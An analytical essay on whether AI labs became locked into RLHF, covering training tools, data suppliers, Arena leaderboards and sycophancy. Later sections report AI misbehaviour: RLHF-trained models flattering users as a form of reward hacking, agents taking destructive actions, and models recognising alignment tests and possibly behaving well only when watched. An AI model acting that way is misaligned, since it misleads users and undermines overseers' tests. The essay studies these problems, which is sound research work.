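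Later evidence supports part of the guess. Microsoft confirmed that Bing used an early version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without further training and had said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. In March, Mikhail Parakhin, who managed the project at Microsoft, said that Bing's new chat modes used models with different fine-tuning and RLHF. Habryka had predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the problem. But this evidence doesn't show that the version Microsoft launched had no RLHF.

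Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it was a poor test of supervised training. Christiano noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither was trained with RLHF. He took this to mean that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney also read live search results, including posts about itself, and Parakhin said that in long conversations it became confused about who had said what. Sydney was rushed, and careful supervised training might have prevented much of its bad behavior.

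Research since then has favored RLHF. The *RLHF Book* cites studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that RLHF generalizes far better across domains than instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and answers). This matters for a public chatbot because its users ask for things that nobody planned for. As Christiano thought, OpenAI could probably have attracted a large audience in 2022 with a chatbot trained like text-davinci-002, but Habryka was probably right that it would have been a worse product, especially when users tried to make it misbehave.

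### The doubts of 2023 and why they faded

According to the *RLHF Book*, many companies still doubted that they needed RLHF after ChatGPT's success, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. In the first half of 2023, academic groups and companies released Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Dolly, small chat models trained by imitation on limited human data and a larger amount of model-written text. These models impressed people with how much they resembled ChatGPT.

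The paper *LIMA* supplied a theory for this view, proposing that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment. Lambert objects that a few thousand examples can greatly improve a model's scores on tests of chat quality without improving its performance on harder tasks. He says this is why Meta would not have trained its Llama chat models on the *LIMA* data alone.

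The imitation models also depended on RLHF more than they appeared to. The Alpaca team generated its training examples with text-davinci-003, and the Vicuna team used conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained both of those models with RLHF. The results showed that a developer could cheaply reproduce much of the effect of RLHF by copying such a model, but not that a lab could have reached the same quality without one.

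Cost also contributed to doubts about RLHF, which Lambert says lasted longest among open developers who could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on data. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues wrote that people often called reward models central to RLHF's performance, but very few were open and little had been published about how labs trained or evaluated them. Small groups therefore had to either trust OpenAI's claims about the value of RLHF or pay to test it themselves.

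Opinion changed when preference training became cheaper. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in May 2023, trains on preference data without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It had little effect until the autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) and released strong models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Lambert says that from late 2023, developers needed some form of preference tuning to release a good model. In 2024, technical reports on Llama 3.1 and Nemotron gave outsiders more evidence that large companies relied on far more extensive post-training than academic papers had described.

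Lambert knows this history firsthand but is not neutral, since he built an RLHF team at the start of 2023 and worked on Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. He says the companies that embraced RLHF early "ended up winning out", and gives Anthropic as the example. Anthropic's success is weak evidence for the method, because the company also had skilled researchers, a lot of money and its own large models.

How the doubters came to adopt preference training is better evidence that it had merit. They had tried to do without it and had a financial reason to continue. They adopted it after open models that used it performed well, and most chose DPO over the reward model and PPO that OpenAI had popularized. Developers who only wanted to imitate OpenAI would have had less reason to change its method so much.

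OpenAI had named RLHF as the method behind ChatGPT, and many developers were trying to reproduce ChatGPT's behavior, so they naturally looked for a cheaper way to learn from comparisons before they tried other kinds of feedback. Their experience is good evidence that preference data improved on the imitation training they had been using, but much weaker evidence that comparisons were the best kind of feedback to collect, because few of them had tested anything else.

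## Tools, data suppliers and skills built around RLHF

As RLHF spread, programmers wrote software for it, companies recruited people to compare answers, and engineers learned how to turn those comparisons into better models. The second test for lock-in is whether these investments made it harder to switch to another method. They could do so only if they were less useful with that other method, so it matters what else each can be used for.

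### Training software

The first open libraries for RLHF, including RL4LMs, trlX and TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), gave developers outside the large labs working code for PPO and the four models it uses. Later libraries were broader, so developers did not have to write every alternative to PPO from scratch. OpenRLHF and verl, for example, can both run PPO or GRPO, and can take the reward from either a reward model or a program that checks the answer.

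Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) describe a still more general toolkit, AlignTune, which runs on top of TRL and a faster library, Unsloth. Users can switch between SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO and six newer algorithms related to GRPO by changing one setting. Several of those six came out only in 2025, so a new algorithm can reach a public toolkit within about a year.

AlignTune also has 43 built-in reward functions, including tests of whether code runs and whether a mathematical answer is correct. Users can combine them into one weighted score, for example 0.3 for length, 0.4 for sentiment and 0.3 for safety. The toolkit can then train a reward model to predict that score and use that model in PPO. A developer can therefore keep the reward model and PPO without collecting any human comparisons.

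A much larger project shows the same flexibility. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. The team used one program, adapted from the open-source library Slime, to run SFT and all seven reinforcement learning stages. In the search stage, an AI grader compared the model's answer with the correct one. In the last stage, RLHF, an open reward model supplied the score. A team with this software could drop the RLHF stage and run the others as before.

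The newer methods needed additional software. To train the model to use tools, the Amazon team built a separate layer called Rufus-Gym, which gives each attempt at a coding task its own virtual machine. The machine preserves files and running programs while the model works. Ordinary RLHF doesn't need this, because the model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. A small team might stay with RLHF to avoid the extra engineering. But the newer methods would require that work even if nobody had adopted RLHF, so it isn't evidence of lock-in.

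Finding out whether another method is better can be harder than running it. Lyngkhoi and colleagues point out that Unsloth changes a library that other programs share, so two runs with identical settings can train differently depending on which part of the software loaded first. They argue that without standard tools, researchers cannot easily tell a better method from a quirk of the code. They have a toolkit to promote, but DPO's early history supports their argument, since DPO had little effect until developers found the right learning rate. Problems like this favor the method a team has already tuned.

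### Buying comparisons

In his textbook, Lambert describes how labs buy human comparisons. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and typically runs for six weeks, with a new batch of data each week. The lab and the supplier agree on detailed instructions for the raters, then revise them as the early batches come in. The lab usually discards more of those batches than of later ones. It hopes the data will improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. Large projects repeat the process many times. Meta, for example, collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

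The schedule is tight because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. If a model has already learned to explain why the sky is blue to a seven-year-old without mentioning wavelengths, it learns very little from a comparison that penalizes a paragraph about scattering coefficients. It would learn more from a choice between two of the simple explanations it writes. Lambert says this need for fresh data is not well documented, but he cites a 2025 study of reward models and notes that early versions of Claude and Llama 2 benefited from repeated rounds of RLHF.

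Comparisons therefore lose value as a lab moves from one model to the next. Lambert thinks labs probably waste millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a finished model. This makes RLHF easier to leave, because a lab that has to buy new comparisons for its next model can spend the money on something else without giving up much that is still useful.

The ability to use the data does last. Lambert says a lab needs its training software, evaluations and plans ready before the first batch arrives, or the data may go stale while the team catches up. New buyers are also at a disadvantage because suppliers favor large or famous customers and schedule experts in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Suppliers also discount the first batches to get training teams "hooked".

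These obstacles make human comparisons hard to start using, which is different from making them hard to stop using. Lambert says that many new teams avoid human data altogether and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Unlike in Arthur's model, the popularity of human comparisons also deterred adoption, because it made raters scarce and pushed some newcomers toward substitutes. Established labs have the opposite incentive, since they would lose an advantage over those newcomers if comparisons stopped mattering.

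### Why old preference data stays in use

Teams that cannot afford to collect their own human comparisons often use public datasets. One of the most durable is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in 2022, which contains pairs of answers that people judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Newer human data is scarce, partly because suppliers' default contracts often forbid customers from publishing it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an explanation of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent human preference collections released for models.

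HH-RLHF was still in use in 2026. Lyngkhoi and colleagues use it in AlignTune's examples for both DPO and PPO, and the Amazon team used it in the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air. However, the Amazon team took only the prompts, not the answers or human judgments. The team's own model wrote new answers, which the reward model scored. This avoided stale comparisons and the need to hire raters.

Chang and colleagues chose HH-RLHF after testing alternatives. HelpSteer3 covers more varied tasks, but the reward model could not reliably score answers to its complex prompts. Training on those prompts raised the reward slowly and made the trained model worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. Training on HH-RLHF also damaged other abilities until the team removed defective examples, leaving 75,815 of the original 112,052. Training on the remaining prompts raised the model's win rate from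 83% to 89% on a test of hard questions and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

The team had a good technical reason for using old prompts, so the prompts' continued use is not evidence of habit alone. But the reward model's weaknesses determined which prompts the language model was trained on.

The format of the data may be more entrenched than any particular collection. Developers often start with other kinds of feedback and convert them into pairs:

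- The UltraFeedback collection contains separate ratings of several answers. Developers take the highest-rated answer to each prompt and pair it with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.
- In mathematics, a program can mark each answer right or wrong. To produce preference data, developers pair a right answer with a wrong one.
- In Anthropic's early RLHF work, raters used an eight-point scale to show how strongly they preferred one answer. The reward model learned only which answer they preferred.

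Each conversion discards information. The last one, for example, removes the difference between a choice that a rater found obvious and one that was nearly a tie. Lambert notes that developers have explored alternatives to pairs in less detail. One of them, an algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from approval or disapproval of one answer at a time.

Developers reshape new feedback to fit tools made for pairs of responses, which is the clearest sign of lock-in in the data. It is still uncertain whether this does much harm. Marks on individual words, for instance, are more complicated to collect, and pairs may be worth the loss of detail because they are simple and work well.

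### From comparisons to simulated offices

ChatGPT also changed the business of supplying human judgments. Scale AI provided many of the ratings that labs used for RLHF, according to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, while a newer company, Surge AI, grew with little publicity. *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025) puts Surge's 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion and Scale's at $870 million. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts Scale's revenue at more than $1.4 billion, but the $870 million figure is probably more reliable because Scale reported it.

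Companies of this size could have become a strong force for keeping RLHF if comparisons had been their only product, but they soon sold others. The most important was the reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with a task such as building a table of revenue by region and a grader that checks the result.

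Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at RL environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter by the research group Epoch AI. They report that Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, which used to supply mainly human-labeled data, now also sell environments. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes how Surge moved from example answers and comparisons to rubrics (written lists of criteria for an AI grader) and to environments from 2024. TechBriefly's *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents* (2025) reports a similar move by Scale.

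Prices vary widely, but a lab can buy a substantial number of tasks for the cost of a small contract for comparisons:

| What a lab buys | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, smaller six-week contract | About $500,000 | Lambert |
| One task with a grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

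At these prices, $500,000 would buy 250 to 2,500 tasks, so a lab can move part of its data budget without a huge initial payment. The figures don't show which purchase improves a model more.

Mercor's growth shows how much labs now spend on expert work. The company, which started in 2023 as a recruiting business, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, cites a post by Mercor's co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, saying that annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue projected over a year) had passed $2 billion by June. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent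 two years recreating business software for AI agents to practice on.

Most of what Mercor sells is still people's time. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to Qiezi's Chinese-language article *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). For environments, such contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions, decide how to score an attempt, and sometimes grade the results themselves, according to Kourabi and Patel. A doctor who once chose the better of two medical answers can instead write a list of what a good answer must contain. Suppliers could therefore change products without replacing their workforce. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that the older suppliers' main advantage was that "they have the guys".

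None of these revenue figures separates comparisons from other work, so they can't show whether labs now buy fewer comparisons. Labs could even be buying more of them, with the overall market growing faster. In July 2026, Qiezi still described Surge as a specialist in RLHF and expert preference data. The evidence shows that suppliers added products, but it doesn't show that they stopped selling comparisons.

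New companies have also entered the market. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 that sell environments. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes one that builds simulated offices and licenses corporate data. Barber and Denain observe that the people and companies involved in environments often differ from those involved in RLHF. Labs therefore did not have to wait for their existing suppliers to approve a change in method.

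Labs could also leave a supplier without much difficulty. Several mostly stopped buying from Scale after its 2025 deal with Meta, because they did not want Meta to see what data they were requesting. By January 2026, OpenAI was building its own human data team to reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. These labs still paid for human expertise, but got it from different sources. Kourabi and Patel say people still wrote most rubrics at that time, although some startups were trying to have models write them.

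Environments could eventually create stronger lock-in than comparisons did. Labs have to keep replacing comparisons, but Kourabi and Patel say that labs buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. They also believe that Anthropic requires suppliers in most fields to build for particular software frameworks. Reusable assets and shared standards also made railway gauges hard to change.

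### Which skills carry over

Working with human comparisons takes skill that no software library provides. Lambert describes instruction documents full of unusual cases, and raters whose choices depend too much on an answer's first words, length or formatting. He says correcting for such biases separates good preference data from great. The screen that shows raters the answers can also affect their choices, and few people have studied how.

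A lab would lose some of this knowledge if it gave up comparisons. A specialist in how raters respond to bullet points has less to offer when a program checks the answers. But much of the work is managing experts, which remains necessary. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than supervising them, and that quality control was the main obstacle to producing more tasks. Managers have to make sure, for example, that contractors don't hand the work to a chatbot. A team that has supervised raters for years should be better at this.

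The engineering skills are more general. Chang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning became more stable when the model wrote thousands of answers before each update, and they had to make sure that training used exactly the same tokens the model had produced. These lessons apply whether the score comes from a reward model, a rubric or a test of the code. Teaching has also broadened. Lambert's textbook has RLHF in its title but also covers DPO and RLVR.

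Creating tasks calls for different skills. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and expert prompting mattered more than machine learning skill. This gives labs a reason to hire new people, which takes time, but the existing RLHF team doesn't have to leave or retrain completely.

### What the shared training loop favors

The software, the suppliers and most of the skills now serve several methods, which has made it easier to drop PPO, the learned reward model or human raters. Most of them are still built around the same loop, in which a model attempts a task, the attempt is scored and the model is updated. RLVR uses this loop too, so a lab that already has RLHF can adopt RLVR more easily than a method with a different structure.

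Debate, which Christiano hoped would follow RLHF, fits less well with RLHF's existing tools and data suppliers. It also needs a judge's verdict and could use some of the same training software. But a lab would have to organize exchanges between models and find out whether judges can follow them, and no supplier has built a large business around that. Inferring a reward from how people behave would need records of their behavior, and a network of expert graders is little help in collecting those.

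Training on written text is easier to adopt. Most of these toolkits already support SFT, and a lab that wants to train a model on essays about good behavior can use ordinary text-prediction software, without raters, graders or simulated offices. The method is therefore cheap to try, but a lab's spending on those assets doesn't improve it, while every new environment or improved grader makes training on scored outputs more attractive.

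## Preference comparisons as the measure of a good model

A lab that tries a new training method has to judge whether the resulting model is better. Since 2023, the most prominent test has been to show people two answers and ask which they prefer. Labs collect training data for RLHF the same way. If they judge every method by the kind of feedback that RLHF optimizes for, other methods could look worse than they are, even if the software makes switching easy.

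### How Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley and is now a company called Arena. A visitor to its free website types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it.

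Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because a large crowd would struggle to apply one grading scale consistently. Ziegler and colleagues had given much the same reason for using comparisons in training. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts the total at more than 10 million votes by June 2026.

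Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also turns raters' choices into a reward model's scores. A reward model scores each answer, while Arena gives each language model a single rating. Arena also stretches the scale to resemble chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64%, ignoring ties. On a reward model's scale, the same lead would be a score difference of 0.58.

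The leading models are usually closer than that. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's ranking software, rates models using a set of votes from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash tenth with 1,061. By the formula, the top model would beat the tenth only 59% of the time, so a small advantage in style can move a model several places.

The formula can also rank models that were never compared directly. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B beats C three times as often as it loses, the odds multiply and A should beat C six times out of seven. This works only if the contests are alike, and Arena's prompts have changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. It also reports that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of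 243 public models, whose ratings therefore reflect older prompts. In the paper's simulation with four models, retiring one before the mix of tasks shifted was enough to change the final ranking.

Chiang and colleagues checked the crowd's votes by asking graduate students to judge some of the same pairs of answers after looking up the facts. The students agreed with the crowd on 73% to 83% of the pairs and with each other on 79% to 90%. The crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of comparisons, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The votes are informative, but they give too little weight to accuracy when an error is hard to spot.

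### AI judges and tests of reward models

Human votes take time to collect, so developers also use tests judged by a language model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very costly to obtain. RewardBench applies a similar idea to reward models.

| Test | What happens | Result |
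|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An AI judge grades answers to open-ended questions over several turns. | Average grade |
| AlpacaEval | An AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. | Share of wins |
| Arena-Hard | An AI judge does the same on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. | Share of wins |
| RewardBench | A reward model scores a better and a worse answer to each prompt. | Share of pairs in the right order |

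AI judges reproduce Arena users' votes fairly well. In the same check by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with users about 76% of the time, within the range for the graduate students. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard results and Arena's own rankings. A developer can therefore predict a model's place on the leaderboard without recruiting voters, but the prediction will include the voters' errors.

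RewardBench tests reward models on chat, reasoning and safety. For example, given two explanations of why the sky is blue, a reward model passes if it scores the one a seven-year-old could follow above the one about scattering coefficients. A reward model that is more accurate on such comparisons can still produce a worse assistant. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers train reward models to predict choices but care about how good a language model becomes when it trains on the scores.

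Most such tests also assume that one answer is better for everyone. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four answers to each task in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made a different answer the right one. A prompt from a physics student, for example, would call for the answer with the scattering coefficients. The best of 24 reward models put 70% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%, but picked the right answer out of four only 49% of the time. A reward model can thus learn what people like on average and still miss what a particular user has asked for.

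### The loop between training and testing

These tests can create a loop. A lab trains a model on comparisons, people prefer its answers, and the model rises on leaderboards built from comparisons. Other labs take its rank as evidence that the training method works, so they buy comparisons too and judge the results on the same leaderboards. The loop predates Arena, since the main evidence for InstructGPT was that contractors preferred its answers.

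If the aim is an assistant that people like using, their preferences are a natural way to test it, even if it was trained on preferences too. Arena's voters and prompts are also mostly different from those in any lab's training data. But where preferences and quality diverge, the training and the test share the same errors, so a confident false statement that fools a rater will probably fool a voter as well.

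Singh and colleagues measured how much a model can gain from training on data that resembles the test. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
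|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Singh and colleagues conclude from its flat scores that the model improved on Arena but not overall. That goes somewhat too far, because a short round of fine-tuning rarely adds much academic knowledge, and Arena data could have improved the model's conversation in ways MMLU doesn't measure. But the experiment does show that a lab can double its score on a preference test without a better base model or a new method.

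All three copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or reinforcement learning, so a preference test favors any method that gets a model to write what voters like, not PPO in particular. The parts of RLHF that the loop can entrench are the judging of finished outputs and the pairwise comparison, since a voter on Arena sees two completed answers and nothing about how the models produced them.

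Labs that already do well on Arena also receive more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to that model. This helps the company because some prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. This is an increasing return in Arthur's sense, though it benefits particular companies more than a particular training method.

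Arena's prompts are also skewed. Chiang and colleagues expected most of its users to be hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that they had measured helpfulness and left out safety. Singh and colleagues note that one public sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers who fine-tune on Arena's public data may overfit their models to the formats and subjects popular there.

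Votes also show only which model is better, not whether either is good enough, though the "both are bad" button records some dissatisfaction. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses repeated votes on unchanged model versions to study whether people's standards have risen.

### Length, formatting and the correction for them

In 2024, Arena's operators, a research group called LMSYS, asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. They suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with many headings, lists and bold words. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their correction, which adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

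P(A beats B) = sigmoid(difference in strength + weight × difference in style)

The length variable is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The calculation estimates the weights and the models' strengths together from the votes.

Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249. That makes one unit on the normalized length scale worth about 43 Arena points. No formatting feature had a weight above 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. The correction moved several models a long way:

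| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The analysis can't prove that voters were wrong to prefer the longer answers. LMSYS points out that length and quality may rise together, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. The correction would then penalize some models for being more useful. To separate the two, researchers would need an experiment that varied an answer's length but kept its content the same.

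Other tests have similar repairs. AlpacaEval has a version that controls for length, and the RM-Bench benchmark checks whether style misleads reward models. Arena's *FAQ* describes a ranking system that still combines Bradley–Terry with style control. Each repair kept the pairwise vote and changed how the scores are calculated. David had this pattern in mind when he asked historians to add up the resources spent on patching a flawed system. These patches took few resources, but they can remove only the biases that someone has thought to measure, and length is much easier to measure than flattery or hidden mistakes.

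### Private testing and Llama 4

Developers can also improve a rating by choosing which results to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model under code names, then publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's leaderboard for images. They found no such versions from academic labs.

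Picking the best of several results raises the score even when the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena. The copies received 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them. The gap was well within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, but a company free to publish either score would publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

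The effect grows with the number of versions, but its size is unclear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to Arena about how rarely its model appeared. The test with identical copies is still convincing because it requires no assumptions about anyone's motives.

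A further problem is that the model on the leaderboard may not be the one customers get. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and Singh and colleagues cite the dispute over it when they note that Arena did not guarantee that the ranked version matched the public one. The experimental version still came ninth, with 1,067 points, in the 2025 ratings that LMArena published with its software.

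Meta's 27 attempts show how much a large company valued a high rank, and therefore how strongly the leaderboard could influence post-training. They also show that a lab can pursue that rank just by selecting among variants. A rival method that made a model more honest would have had to compete with dozens of variants chosen for their appeal to voters.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and limit private versions to about three per company. Arena still tests unreleased models under code names, which it describes as a way for the public to influence which versions move forward. It adds a score to the public leaderboard only if the company releases the model and the model meets Arena's requirements. Fresh votes on the released version would correct for luck in its rating, but the model would still benefit from having been tuned to Arena's voters.

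### Whether regulation requires human comparisons

A legal requirement could keep a method in use even after labs had found a better one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document how they adapted those models, including by alignment and fine-tuning, but lets them choose the method. The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, as is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers who use human annotation to write clear instructions, train the annotators and check samples of their work. These duties slightly raise the cost of human annotation but do not require developers to use it.

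### Other ways to judge models in 2026

Preference tests suit a chatbot that answers questions, but labs now sell agents that carry out long tasks. Agentic benchmarks check the result of each task and don't need a second attempt for comparison. Graders work in much the same way in the simulated workplaces that labs buy for training. These benchmarks therefore favor training with verifiable rewards, just as Arena favors training on preferences, and a lab that adopts them may replace one cycle in which testing and training reinforce each other with another.

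Automated alignment tests check for bad behavior that a user might never notice. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) put 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. An AI scored the responses, and people judged some of them to check its reliability. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies a similar method to records of real work. An AI judge follows a rubric for each kind of misbehavior and marks whether it occurred, whether the case was borderline and whether it was severe, as when the agent took a destructive action that is hard to reverse. Anthropic (2026) has run similar simulations on models from six companies.

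These tests drop the pairwise comparison and use people mainly to check the grader. They cover what a model did along the way as well as its final answer. Their main weakness is that the model may recognize the test. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found no sabotage when it gave several Claude models chances to undermine safety research. But it found that models, when asked, could reliably tell its alignment tests from ordinary use. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests.

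Despite this weakness, alignment tests could help a lab decide whether to release a model. People comparing two finished answers could easily miss that an agent had deceived its user or gone beyond its task, so a lab that relied only on their votes might release such an agent.

The newer tests have not replaced preference votes, and Arena's sales suggest that demand for the votes is growing. The company began selling detailed evaluations to labs and other businesses in September 2025, and Constantin reports that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Customers pay by usage rather than by subscription, so they could leave quickly if they stopped finding the votes useful.

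## Sycophancy and reward hacking, and how labs responded

People who compare two answers sometimes choose the one that agrees with them. On Arena, such a vote only affects a ranking, but in RLHF's training data the same choice teaches the model to agree. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy is a common form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the reward's designers did not intend.

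Both problems were known before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the way labs dealt with them is evidence about lock-in.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a home and mentions a preference for buying. Two answers are equally accurate, but one leans toward buying and the other toward renting. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference between the two scores:

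r_agree − r_disagree = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2

RLHF's ideal result multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.2 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. For a model that agreed half the time before training, the outcome depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
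| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

At β = 1 the model agrees exactly as often as raters preferred. With a weaker penalty, it exaggerates their bias.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' average choices exactly, that the bias is the same for every pair, and that training fully optimizes its objective. Training usually stops short of that, so 88% is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its likely size. The figure also assumes that the starting model agrees half the time. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same bias at β = 0.1 would raise that to 7%.

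By the same arithmetic, training can reduce sycophancy. If the user is wrong and raters choose the answer that corrects the mistake 55% of the time, training at β = 0.1 cuts the model's agreement with the user from 50% to 12%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. A few very high scores can therefore matter more than the average score. For example, if every correcting answer scores 0.2, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 1, then the correcting answers have the higher average. At β = 1, a model that started at 50% agreement agrees slightly less often after training. At β = 0.1, it agrees 99.7% of the time, because it has learned to write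 the rare agreeing answers that score 1.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

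Shapira and colleagues propose a fix that subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If agreeing answers all score 0.2 too high, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is 0.2. The penalty would leave the rest of RLHF unchanged, but it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. The model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not train a model with the penalty.

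### What the first studies found

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding particular views on politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models were more likely to repeat the user's view. Two later papers differ on whether the study found that RLHF increased this tendency, but on both readings RLHF did not remove it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) write in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the study found pretrained models already agreed with users and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Casper and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that RLHF can amplify sycophancy in some cases.

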